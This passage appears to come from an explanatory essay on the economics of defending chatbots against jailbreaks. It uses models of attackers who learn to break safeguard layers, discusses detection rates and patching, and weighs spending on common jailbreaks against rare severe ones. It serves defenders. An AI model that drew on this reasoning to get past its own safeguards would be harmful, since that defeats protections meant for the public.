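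Layers also help much less against attackers who learn. In Lohn's second model, an attacker who gets past a layer once can do so every time. The expected number of failures before getting through everything is then

n(1 − x) / x

An attacker who can break defensive layers one at a time fails an average of only 27 times before breaking three layers that each stop nine attempts in ten. A fourth layer raises the average to 36. The defender has to catch the attacker during those failures. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and every attempt has a 5% chance of detection. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is under 5%. Doubling the detection rate reduces it to about one in 100 million.

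A chatbot is unlikely to have 15 independent layers. If it has three that each fail one time in ten, and it faces 100 attackers who learn, each failure would need about a 25% chance of detection to keep the overall risk below 5%. At a detection rate of 1%, a breach is almost certain. Providers can also make learning harder by not revealing which layer blocked an attempt. Lohn assumes that defenders repair every broken layer after catching an attacker, which for an AI model means patching quickly. Lohn's model doesn't count the protection that one repair gives against other attackers, so it may overstate the risk from attacks that people copy.

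### Common weaknesses or rare disasters

A company with a limited budget still has to decide which attacks to work on first. In the "iterated weakest link" model by the security economists Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, a defender knows of several possible weaknesses but is unsure which is the cheapest to exploit. The attacker exploits the cheapest, the defender fixes it, and the attacker moves to the next, until no remaining weakness is worth exploiting. In this model, it can be rational to wait for attacks to reveal what needs fixing.

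Suppose a company has five weaknesses that cost $1,000 each to fix, and only two of them are cheap enough for attackers to exploit. Fixing all five in advance costs $5,000. If each attack does $300 of damage, waiting for the two attacks and then fixing those weaknesses costs $2,600. Waiting is cheaper as long as each attack does less than $1,500 of damage.

FAR.AI's minimum standard also puts common weaknesses first, but without waiting for attackers to find them. It requires a model to withstand known or easily discovered jailbreaks, using defenses that other companies have already published and deployed. Timm and colleagues argue that weaknesses a cheap automated search can find are also easy to patch. They don't claim that meeting the standard makes a model secure.

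The approach works best when attackers copy each other and look for the weakest model. A fix for a widely shared jailbreak stops thousands of people at once, and one company's weak model no longer undermines everyone else's safeguards. The approach also reduces the number of crude attempts, which make careful ones harder to detect.

The main reason to reserve effort for rare attacks is that they can do far more harm than common ones. If a single success could do $10 million of damage, a company shouldn't wait for it to reveal a weakness. Crafted attacks may also go unnoticed, so the company never learns what to fix. Constitutional classifiers, for example, prioritize severe harm by targeting universal jailbreaks for weapons of mass destruction, while other safeguards handle most other misuse.

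In the earlier invented example, crude attempts caused an expected $1 million of damage a year and crafted ones $50 million. Suppose each $100,000 spent on common weaknesses removes 90% of the remaining damage from crude attempts. The first $100,000 prevents $900,000 of damage, but the second prevents only $90,000, less than it costs. Spending $100,000 on defending against crafted attacks pays for itself if it prevents just 0.2% of their damage. On these numbers, the company should spend $100,000 on the common weaknesses and most of the rest of its budget on the severe ones.

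A company can see within days whether a fix has stopped a common jailbreak, but it cannot directly measure a 0.2% reduction in attacks that it rarely or never observes. It may therefore keep spending on defenses against crude attacks simply because the results are easier to see. Long tests by skilled outsiders, like those that broke the two-stage classifier, are one of the few ways to find out whether defenses against the less visible attacks are working.
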